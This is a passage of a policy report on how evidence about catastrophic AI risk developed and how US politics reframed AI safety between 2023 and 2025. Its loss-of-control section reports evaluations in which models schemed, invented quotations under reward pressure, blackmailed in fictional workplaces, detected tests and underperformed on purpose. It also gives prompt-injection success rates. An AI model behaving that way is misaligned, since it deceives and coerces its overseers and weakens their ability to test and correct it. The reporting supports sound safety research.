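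Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in 2025 that AI would "almost certainly" make hacking more effective by 2027, while also offering new tools for defence. On the centre's own scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%. The prediction covered cyber attacks in general, most of which are far from catastrophic. An attack would have to disable something like a power grid for a long time to cause deaths on the scale that governments had in mind at Bletchley.

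AISI published its own test results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The best models of early 2024 had completed about one in ten cyber tasks suited to an apprentice, and models in 2025 completed about half. The public saw these figures only after official framing had changed. British ministers had probably seen earlier versions, since Kyle had mentioned the trend in his letter of February 2025.

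Such abilities also mattered outside tests. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Claude also reported finding login details that did not work, which slowed the hackers down.

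Anthropic was the only source for most of this account and released few technical details that others could check. Even if it is entirely accurate, the hackers stole information and killed nobody. The case is good evidence that criminals and spies can use AI for most stages of an attack. The case came too late to explain anything governments wrote before August 2025.

All these results belong to their time, and by late 2026 the leading models were far more capable.

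### Loss of control

People could lose control of an AI system only if it had abilities that allowed it to escape correction, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself to other computers, and it used them. It would do so either because somebody told it to or because its training had gone wrong. In May 2024 and January 2025, Bengio reported broad agreement among experts that existing models lacked the necessary abilities.

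Researchers had, however, begun to find early signs of some of these abilities. Before releasing o1, OpenAI commissioned an outside organisation to test it for "scheming", meaning pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. The testers concluded that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming. In January 2025, Bengio described overall progress towards such abilities as modest.

Other evidence showed how training can go wrong. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on ratings of its summaries from people who had little time and often missed mistakes. Because the training rewarded whatever the raters liked, the summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and some included invented quotations. The result shows how deceptive behaviour can arise without anyone intending it, although inventing quotations is far less serious than an AI system that people cannot switch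 off.

In 2025, Anthropic and others placed models from several developers in fictional workplaces where the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. Some models produced blackmail threats. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that giving the models a way to escalate their concerns greatly reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. The researchers had designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results do not show how often a model would do the same in an ordinary office.

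Another difficulty is that some models can tell when they are being tested. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a small number of studies in which models recognised a test and produced outputs that could mislead the testers, for example by performing below their ability. Almost all of this evidence came from laboratories, and other researchers found that models were not yet good enough at such behaviour to cause harm in real use.

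This makes reassuring results harder to trust, because a model that hides a dangerous tendency during a test behaves the same as one with nothing to hide. Seth and Sankarapu therefore argue that tests of behaviour can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks a hidden aim. They want testers to examine what happens inside models as well. In one study, researchers who did so caught at least 95% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But outside testers rarely have the access needed to repeat this.

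Models also became able to work alone for longer, which matters because a system that can complete only short tasks is easy to supervise. One group of researchers measures software tasks by how long they take a person. By that measure, the longest tasks that the best models could complete half the time grew from 18 minutes to more than two hours in about a year. Models did much worse in less tidy conditions. The best ones completed about 30% of the tasks in a simulated software firm, and the top success rate on one test of everyday web tasks, such as planning a trip, was 12%.

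### Did safeguards keep up?

In a second update, published in November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found some progress on safeguards, which can reduce risk by stopping people from using a model's dangerous abilities. At least 12 companies had published plans for testing their most advanced models and limiting the dangers, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Developers were also getting better at defending models against prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model instructions meant to get round its safeguards. But skilled attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

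Models that anyone can download pose a separate problem because their developers cannot withdraw them after release or monitor how people use them. Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from such models, but others have restored it by retraining the models on fewer than 100 examples. Removing the knowledge from the training data seems to work better. By late 2025, the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in mid-2025 may have given only about a year of protection before someone could download a similar model without them.

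### Why experts still disagreed

Experts remained divided as the evidence improved. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, recorded in January 2025 that some experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible, while others thought it likely. A third group thought the chance was modest but the possible harm so great that governments should prepare. Some experts expected large-scale harm from AI in general within a few years, and others thought it was decades away. The interim version of the report had described similar disagreements.

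The best-known sceptical account is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to reorganise to benefit from it. In their view, high test scores are a poor guide to how quickly AI will change the world. They favour making society more resilient over trying to keep powerful models from people who would misuse them. Both had also contributed to the January 2025 assessment, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as an adviser, so they knew the opposing evidence well.

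Several findings support them. AI had changed overall employment and wages very little by October 2025, even though many people used it at work. In one small trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. The gap between test scores and performance in realistic workplaces was large in almost every field researchers examined.

The comparison with electricity works less well for deliberate attacks. A company may need years to change how its staff work, but a small group of hackers can start using a new model on the day it comes out. The spying campaign of 2025 is an example. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders will use the same models and that society has other defenses, such as better network security and controls on dangerous materials. How reassuring that is depends on the hazard, because a software company can release a fix within days,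 but a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer to develop and distribute.

Bengio called the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may spend money on measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but firm proof may arrive too late for them to do anything. New results had not removed this dilemma by February 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" and gave high uncertainty as one reason careful analysis was so valuable there.

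### What was known on four dates

The table gives the public record on the dates that matter most for judging the official texts.

| Date | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023: Bletchley summit | Expert warnings; no full results from a study comparing AI with internet search | Models could help unskilled hackers with phishing | Expert warnings; no model thought capable |
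| 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order | No significant uplift from 2023 models; o1's plans often rated above experts' plans | Rapid progress at finding flaws; failure at longer exercises | No model thought capable; basic scheming abilities in tests |
| 10–14 February 2025: Paris summit and AISI's new name | The same results, now in a full international assessment | The same | The same, with continued disagreement about likelihood |
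| 23 July 2025: US AI Action Plan | A model beats 94% of virologists at troubleshooting; Anthropic and OpenAI unable to rule out serious misuse | Official forecast of more effective attacks by 2027; models still weak at complete attacks | Deceptive outputs and blackmail in experiments; little evidence from real use |

The public evidence became more worrying between 2023 and 2025, especially on biological weapons. The January 2024 results, which showed only weak evidence of risk, were sound, but they covered models from 2023. Any official who relied on them in 2025 would have been using evidence a full generation of models out of date.

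Trump revoked Biden's order nine days before the full international assessment came out on 29 January 2025, so he cannot have been responding to it. However, OpenAI had raised its biological risk rating for o1 in 2024, and his advisers could have read about that.

Very little new evidence about the dangers themselves appeared in the three and a half weeks between the revocation and AISI's new name. The main news concerned capability and cost. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that its newer model o3 did far better than o1 on difficult tests of programming and scientific reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 showed that such models could be much cheaper to run. In a late note to the assessment, Bengio warned that the trends behind o3 could have "profound implications" for AI risks, although nobody yet had the information to confirm or rule out an immediate danger.

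A relaxed official tone would be hardest to reconcile with the public evidence in July 2025. When the White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, two leading American companies had already said they could not rule out that their newest products would help someone make a biological weapon. One of them, OpenAI, had released ChatGPT Agent with that warning six days earlier.

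## How did AI safety become a party issue in the United States?

Donald Trump promised to cancel Executive Order 14110 more than a year before he did so, and before anyone had published full results on whether AI models could help people make biological weapons. This promise is the main link between the election and the change in how officials framed AI risk. By the time Trump won, his party had committed itself to cancelling the order, which was the main American policy on catastrophic AI risk, for reasons that had little to do with that risk.

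### The promise to repeal Biden's order

Trump promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in early December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed it. He said he would do so immediately on returning to office and would also outlaw AI censorship of Americans, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden's executive order* quotes him telling the crowd that Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had admitted to "weaponizing artificial intelligence" against people for their political speech. The Washington Examiner attributed this claim to Trump and reported only that Mayorkas had spoken in favour of AI and of progress in handling its risks, including misinformation.

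In its election platform of 8 July, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. The platform covers AI in two sentences under the heading "Champion Innovation", between cryptocurrency and space travel. The first calls the order "dangerous" and says that it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas". The second says that Republicans instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Neither sentence mentions weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control, and none of the platform's twenty headline promises is about AI. The campaign did not answer reporters who asked for details. Fortune (2024) noted that Trump mentioned AI once in his 92-minute convention speech that month, to say how much electricity it would need.

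The free-speech argument fits the order badly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) pointed out that Biden had not restricted speech, although he had sought standards for watermarking, which labels content as AI-generated. Republicans had stronger grounds for complaint outside the order. The federal government was helping to pay for iVerify, a UN-backed programme that helps developing countries identify misinformation. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee warned that officials who had pressured social media companies were now "setting their sights" on AI. But these complaints were about grants and officials' dealings with companies, and a president could have stopped both without changing the rule that made developers report tests for biological weapons.

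The platform's phrase "Radical Leftwing ideas" had a clearer target. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 Biden's order had produced guidance on how agencies should use AI in areas such as government benefits, and a rule applying anti-discrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. A conservative could reasonably object to either. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order for Biden, told TIME it would be worrying if the Trump campaign also considered the national security safeguards to be radical liberal ideas. Nothing in the platform suggests that its drafters distinguished those safeguards from the measures on benefits and discrimination.

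On innovation, Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that Biden's order placed complex burdens on small businesses. But its main duty on developers applied only to models larger than any company had trained when Biden signed it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had a better objection. He argued in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". This objection applies however dangerous AI may be, because it concerns who should make the rules.

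Evidence about risk seems to have played no part in the Republican push to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Between Trump's promise of repeal at a rally and the party platform, RAND, OpenAI and the interim International AI Safety Report all found no strong evidence that models helped would-be bioweapon makers. Republicans could have used these findings to support repeal, but the platform cited none of them. Two months after the platform, tests of OpenAI's o1 produced much more worrying results, and Trump still kept his promise.

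### How "safety" came to cover speech and bias

Trump had no long record of opposing AI rules. In 2019 he became the first president to sign an executive order on AI, which directed agencies to protect civil liberties and privacy, and he later signed another promoting "trustworthy" AI in government. Biden's administration kept those policies. In July 2024 Aaron Cooper, a lobbyist for software companies, told Fortune he still saw "a lot of similarity" between the two presidents' approaches.

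Between the two presidencies, conservatives had come to distrust the word "safety" because of social media. Platforms' "trust and safety" teams decide which posts to remove, and many Republicans believed these teams silenced conservatives under pressure from officials. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied this grievance to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

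Andreessen called the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code and has no goals. He said that people with a different worry, that AI might produce hate speech or misinformation, used the term "AI alignment". He saw them as the same sort of people who had pressed social media companies to remove posts. He argued that once a system exists for restricting even the worst content, officials and campaigners will keep demanding that it restrict more. He thought this would matter more for AI than for social media because AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world".

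The argument about speech is a serious one, since a government that can inspect a model before release could also complain about its politics. But Andreessen's use of "alignment" was misleading. Researchers mostly use the word for getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, which includes preventing loss of control. Anyone who learned the term from his essay might mistake research on deceptive models for censorship. That October he published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" and "trust and safety" together as bad ideas, as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).

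Chatbots made it easy to associate AI safety with left-wing politics. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from answering prompts for hateful, violent or adult content, and that conservatives complained such limits reflected left-wing views. Elon Musk and other Trump allies called the result "woke AI". Developers train models to refuse requests for racist jokes in much the same way as they train them to refuse requests for nerve gas recipes, and far more users run into the first kind of refusal.

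Democrats had also broadened the term. Two days after Biden signed his order, Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for the Bletchley summit, asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. She urged governments to consider "the full spectrum of AI risk". Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, praised her for widening the conversation. Harris's point about harms that people already suffer was fair, but it also gave Republicans who disliked Democratic policy on discrimination a reason to dislike "AI safety" as a whole. By February 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) observed that, for some people, the term had grown to include emotional harm, "a highly partisan issue".

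### Investors and donors

On 14 December 2023, shortly after Trump's rally in Iowa, Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz announced in *Politics and the Future* (Horowitz, 2023) that their firm would fund political candidates for the first time. He called the firm's members "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would back anyone supporting an "optimistic technology-enabled future". He opposed regulating "math, FLOPs", a reference to the computing thresholds in Biden's order, and accused the largest technology companies of seeking rules that would protect their monopolies.

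Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz discussed the Republican proposals on AI with Trump at a dinner, and in July 2024 they endorsed him on their podcast. Horowitz read out the Republican promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI and said it "sounds like a good plan to me". That month JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, told a Senate hearing that premature regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents", days before Trump picked him as his running mate.

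Donations from the technology industry followed, or in some cases came first. In June 2024 Trump said on a podcast that "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, lists $4.5 million from Andreessen to Right for America, a pro-Trump fund, and $844,600 to a joint fund for Trump's campaign and the Republican Party. After the election Andreessen said he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, helping with policy (Pringle, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says half of his time goes to helping Trump*).

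In July 2024 Andreessen, one of these donors, named taxes, AI and cryptocurrency as his reasons for backing Trump, and called a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains the "final straw" (Fortune, 2024). He later gave AI a larger role. On Joe Rogan's podcast he described White House meetings in the spring of 2024 as "very alarming". *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, a sympathetic opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, presented those meetings as the reason he endorsed Trump. Both accounts may be partly true, but the earlier one is probably the better guide to his thinking at the time.

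Trump announced that he would repeal Biden's order before Andreessen and Horowitz's firm began funding candidates, so they did not give him the idea. Their influence is easier to see in the reasons for repeal. Trump talked about censorship at the rally, whereas the platform put innovation first and used language close to theirs. But the industry groups NetChoice and TechNet and several think tanks had been making the same case since Biden signed the order, so Republicans could have taken it from any of them. The investors more clearly helped Trump after his promise, when they gave him money, policy advice and the support of people who knew the industry.

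### Why early agreement broke down

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, offer the most detailed account of how American politicians divided over AI. They studied state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when AI policy looked bipartisan, and asked what made particular proposals split the parties. They call such features "partisan triggers" and identify four:

- **The definition of the problem.** Republicans and Democrats agreed more readily about secrecy than about racial bias.
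- **The policy tool.** A duty to inform people divides legislators less than a stricter rule or a larger government agency.
- **The people involved.** Academics can reassure both parties, while a fight between businesses and civil rights groups tends to split them.
- **The policy field.** A proposal about AI can inherit old quarrels about policing, insurance or employment.

Politicians and lobbyists can try to avoid these quarrels by attaching AI to a friendlier field, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping".

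They looked closely at four cases in which states had passed AI rules. In Illinois, they followed the same hiring law through a later amendment.

| Law | Problem stressed in debate | What it required | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: tools that assess defendants before trial | Racial bias, then secrecy | Public access to information about the tools | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of video job interviews | Transparency and privacy | Notice to applicants and their consent | Bipartisan |
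| Illinois, 2021: amendment on AI in hiring | Racial bias | Reports on the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Discrimination | Testing and reporting by insurers | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several risks, including bias | A pause on new purchases by police and public schools | Bipartisan |

In Idaho, the Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, first wanted to require developers to show that their tools were free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem, so he dropped the requirement and argued instead for letting the public see inside the "black box". The bill then passed the Republican-dominated legislature unanimously. The powerful American Bail Coalition backed it, because its members sell bail insurance and would lose business if courts used algorithms to release more defendants.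 Republicans who usually listen to business could therefore support regulation for business reasons.

The Illinois comparison is less clear because legislators changed the tool and the problem at the same time. They moved from notifying applicants to collecting data on race, so either change could explain the new opposition. Colorado helps separate the two explanations. Its 2022 law on facial recognition was stricter in some ways than the insurance law, but it won votes from Republicans who had fiercely opposed regulating insurers a year earlier. Six academics gave evidence for it, whereas none had appeared in the insurance debate.

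Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. The parties largely agreed on general questions. About 65% of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed more on specific questions. While 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, only 38% of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

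The researchers therefore suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted weak rules as a first step towards stronger ones, while Republicans may have accepted them to prevent stronger ones. Such an agreement would break down once somebody proposed stronger rules.

Only about 2% of the legislators the researchers contacted took part in the study, which examined only bills that became law and included no cases involving catastrophic risk. The researchers collected their data before Biden's order, so they could not test how it affected party loyalties. Still, the order contained nearly everything on their list. It imposed mandatory duties on companies, gave federal agencies more work, and combined tests for biological weapons with policies on civil rights. Trump then linked the whole order to the dispute over social media censorship, on which the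 parties were already divided.

### Voters and local officials

Republican politicians were not simply following their voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, and another 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 percentage points to 16, in the year when ChatGPT appeared. Republicans and Democrats had fairly similar expectations of what AI would do, and disagreed mainly about policy.

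A June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, reported by TIME, found no gap between the parties. Three-quarters of each party's voters preferred a "careful controlled approach" over developing AI as fast as possible to be first. The wording probably increased support for caution, since few people object to being careful, but the poll shows that the platform was not a response to strong demand for speed from Republican voters.

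Republicans and Democrats diverged in their support for AI development only after the 2024 election. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey that has asked 11 American adults a day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). It had 8,551 respondents by the end of May 2026. Average Republican support rose above Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Trump won, and stayed there. Support across the whole sample was already falling by then or soon began to, and it dropped from an average of 0.99 in the first 30 daily results to 0.46 in the last 30.

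Jones suggests that people may like a powerful technology more when their own party is about to control the government. He also mentions Democrats' dislike of Musk and the growing commercial use of AI as possible explanations, and says he cannot tell from the data which is right. His online panel does not perfectly represent the country, and with about 330 respondents a month, divided by party, the crossover cannot be dated very precisely. The survey question was also about support for AI development rather than fear of catastrophe. Still, Trump had promised repeal a year before Republican voters became more enthusiastic about AI than Democratic voters, so it looks as though Republican voters followed their party's leaders or responded to its victory.

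### Exceptions in both parties

Neither party was united on AI safety. In September 2023 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that an independent body license companies developing the most advanced models. In April 2024 two Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, joined the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King in proposing federal oversight of frontier AI to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. These proposals went further than Biden's order, which did not include licensing.

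Democrats split over California's SB 1047. The bill, written by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt plans to prevent catastrophic harm and held them responsible if they failed to take reasonable care. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress from California opposed it. Elon Musk, who had already endorsed Trump, supported it. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models without considering whether people used them in risky settings. In California, where many AI companies are based, a politician's ties to the industry could matter as much as party.

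The parties also shared some of the language that later replaced warnings of catastrophe. At the Democratic convention in August 2024, Harris promised that "America, not China" would win the competition for the century. GZERO Media quoted the speech alongside her party's call for more regulation. In December, after Trump's victory, a House task force led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu still agreed on 89 recommendations about AI, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024).

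Some Republicans kept proposing safety rules after their party returned to power. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in 2026 Trump officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills that would impose safety and transparency requirements on AI companies. The White House would not have needed to do this if Republicans had settled on opposing such rules.

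## What did the new US administration change in 2025, and what did it keep?

Donald Trump cancelled Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as he had promised during his campaign. Over the next six months, his administration ended Biden's reporting requirements for AI developers and removed "safety" from the name of the federal institute that tests AI models. But it kept the institute, and in July recommended that it continue checking whether models could help people build weapons. The administration also proposed a stricter rule than Biden's for screening orders for genetic material.

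### Two orders in four days

In Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), President Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the order on AI, which is listed between one about COVID-19 vaccination and one about sanctions over the West Bank. He gave no reason specific to AI. In two short paragraphs covering the whole list, he wrote that diversity programmes had corrupted federal institutions, that open borders had endangered Americans, and that "climate extremism" had driven up inflation and overburdened businesses with regulation.

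The complaint about diversity fits part of Biden's AI order. Biden wrote that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights, and cited his February 2023 order on racial equity, which Trump revoked in the same list. An official looking for diversity policies could easily have picked out the AI order. But nothing in Trump's text suggests that anyone had considered what would happen to the AI order's provisions on biological weapons.

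Trump was more cautious about Biden's national security memoranda, giving his national security adviser 45 days to review them and recommend which to cancel. Biden's memorandum on AI, which also provided for tests of frontier models, was therefore still in force after the first day.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He again cited no finding about risk. He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The phrase "human flourishing" had also appeared in the Republican platform.

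The order's instructions had more effect than its statement of policy. Trump told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy or obstructed it. Agencies would then suspend, revise or cancel those measures. The budget office had 60 days to revise two of Biden's memoranda on the government's use of AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

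Such a review made it likely that agencies would drop some of Biden's measures and keep others. A rule that makes companies report to the government is much easier to describe as a barrier to innovation than a government team that tests whether a chatbot can help someone make nerve gas, especially if companies take part in the tests voluntarily.

### Vance in Paris

JD Vance, the new vice president, presented the policy to foreign leaders at the Paris summit on 11 February. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, as Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". The US declined to sign the summit's final statement.

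In *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), the law firm Mintz listed four priorities from Vance's speech: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and ensuring that AI helped workers. None of these depends on a view about how dangerous AI is. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his remark that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

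The threats Vance described came from abroad. According to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that hostile foreign adversaries had used AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech, and that some authoritarian governments had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. He promised that the administration would block such efforts, "full stop". His account of the threats did not include an American developer losing control of its own model.

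The full International AI Safety Report had come out 13 days before the speech. Vance could have used it to argue that loss of control was still remote, because the experts broadly agreed that existing models lacked the necessary abilities. Instead, he argued that countries that worried about safety would fall behind. He could have made that argument whatever the latest tests had found, so the speech is better evidence that the change of government drove official framing than that new findings did.

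### A new name for the institute

The new priorities soon affected the American institute's outside partners. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST, which houses the institute, had revised its agreement with members of the institute's research consortium. The new version dropped AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills NIST expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias.

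Some of the consortium's work on catastrophic risk also lapsed. ANSI (2026), which coordinates American technical standards, reported in May 2026 that NIST was expanding and renaming the consortium. NIST announced at the same time that it was restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, so the group must have stopped work at some point, though it is unclear when. The group was made up of volunteers, and the institute's own staff may have continued testing during the pause.

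On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators and, in the next sentence, that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards".

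Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick may have meant rules about speech in the first part and technical security in the second, but he gave no example of the censorship and cited no test results.

Most of CAISI's tasks would have suited its predecessor. Lutnick wanted it to write security guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would also look for backdoors (hidden ways to take control of a system) in AI from hostile countries. But he also gave it the diplomatic job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is awkward for a body that also tests American products, because a frank report of a danger could help a foreign regulator argue for regulation.

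Lutnick told CAISI to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not explicitly exclude loss of control, but an official who wanted CAISI to ignore it could cite the word "demonstrable", because nearly all the early signs of it had come from laboratory experiments. In effect, Lutnick chose to wait until a danger had shown itself, which is one side of Bengio's "evidence dilemma".

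Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the announcement in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, describing it as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Lutnick's list of tasks supports that description for weapons and hacking.

### Biden's order and the Action Plan compared

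The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 under the names of Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his AI and cryptocurrency adviser; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. The table compares the plan with the text of Biden's order in the Federal Register. "Dropped" means the measure is missing from the plan.

| Subject | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's Action Plan, July 2025 | Outcome |
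|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Developers of very large models report training plans, security measures and test results | No duty; government tests models "in partnership with" developers | Dropped |
| Model testing | NIST writes guidelines; the Energy Department builds tools to test for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers | CAISI leads tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives risks | Kept, under a renamed institute |
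| Biological safeguards | Federally funded researchers buy genetic material from suppliers that screen orders; a supplier's own assurance can be enough | The same requirement, with enforcement; suppliers share data about suspicious customers | Kept, and stricter on paper |
| Cyber security | Yearly risk assessments for critical infrastructure; steps towards mandatory guidelines | A new centre for sharing information about threats; guidance for companies; plans for AI incidents | Kept, but voluntary for companies |
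| Loss of control | Evasion of human control is one of three example dangers; companies report tests for self-replication | No mention of it as a danger | Dropped |
| Interpretability and control research | No dedicated programme in the section on safety and security | A research programme led by DARPA | Added |
| Bias | AI must not worsen discrimination | NIST removes diversity from its risk guidance; agencies buy only models free of "ideological bias" | Civil rights aim dropped; political aim added |
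| Downloadable models | Consultation and a report on their risks and benefits | Government encourages them | Review of risks dropped; promotion added |
| Competition with China | China absent from the guiding principles; safety cooperation even with "competitors" | Stronger chip controls; tests of Chinese models; resistance to Chinese influence in international bodies | Added |

Biden's order had more force than the White House's 2025 plan. It gave named officials instructions, often with deadlines of 90 to 270 days, while the plan listed "recommended policy actions", nearly all without dates. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote on the day the plan was published that its value would depend on how agencies carried it out (Bullock, 2025, *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*). "Kept" in the table therefore means that the White House said it wanted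 to continue something, and a reader would need to check later budgets and staffing to know whether it did.

The end of the reporting duties is the clearest loss for anyone worried about catastrophe, because officials no longer have the right to hear about a very large model before a company trains it. Under CAISI's voluntary agreements, they learn only what a company agrees to share. This may work well while companies want good relations with Washington, but it works worst when a company is in a hurry or has found something embarrassing.

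The White House plan also left out Biden's reporting rules for cloud companies and proposed other ways to watch foreign developers, such as using features on advanced chips to verify which country the chips are in. It also proposed controls on more of the parts used in chip-making machines. The plan's aim was to keep American computing power away from rival states, whereas the concern in Biden's order was foreign hackers.

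The new White House seems to have designed its biological safeguards to fix a weakness in Biden's executive order, which had suggested that suppliers of genetic material could simply attest that they screened purchases. The new White House asked for "enforcement mechanisms" instead of voluntary attestation. It also wanted suppliers to share data, which would make it harder for a customer rejected by one company to try another.

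Biden's approach to hacking relied more on regulation. He told officials to prepare guidelines for power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and then to take steps to make suitable parts mandatory. The Action Plan has no equivalent. It acknowledges that many owners of critical infrastructure have little money, and expresses hope that AI tools for defence will help them keep up with attackers.

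Both documents use the word "bias", but Biden meant AI that treats people unfairly in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare, while Trump's officials meant chatbots that favour left-wing views. The officials told NIST to delete references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk, and told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. None of this concerns catastrophic risk, though it took up some of the same institute's time.

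Biden had asked for a report on the benefits and security risks of downloadable AI models, including the risk that people would remove their safeguards. In its 2025 plan, the new administration praised these models as useful to start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and said they had "geostrategic value" because businesses worldwide might adopt American ones. It did not mention the removal of safeguards in that passage, even though researchers had already restored dangerous knowledge to such models with very little retraining. Biden had not restricted the models, but officials did stop asking a question about catastrophic risk, and the institute's new name cannot explain that change.

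### Did catastrophic risk disappear?

The words "catastrophic", "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in *America's AI Action Plan*. But "catastrophic" does not appear in the safety and security section of Biden's order either. Biden conveyed the scale of the danger by naming weapons of mass destruction and the evasion of human control, so it is fair to judge the plan by the dangers it names.

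America's AI Action Plan said that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and listed cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons among them. It also said that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". These passages are evidence that the administration still recognised the risk of catastrophic misuse.

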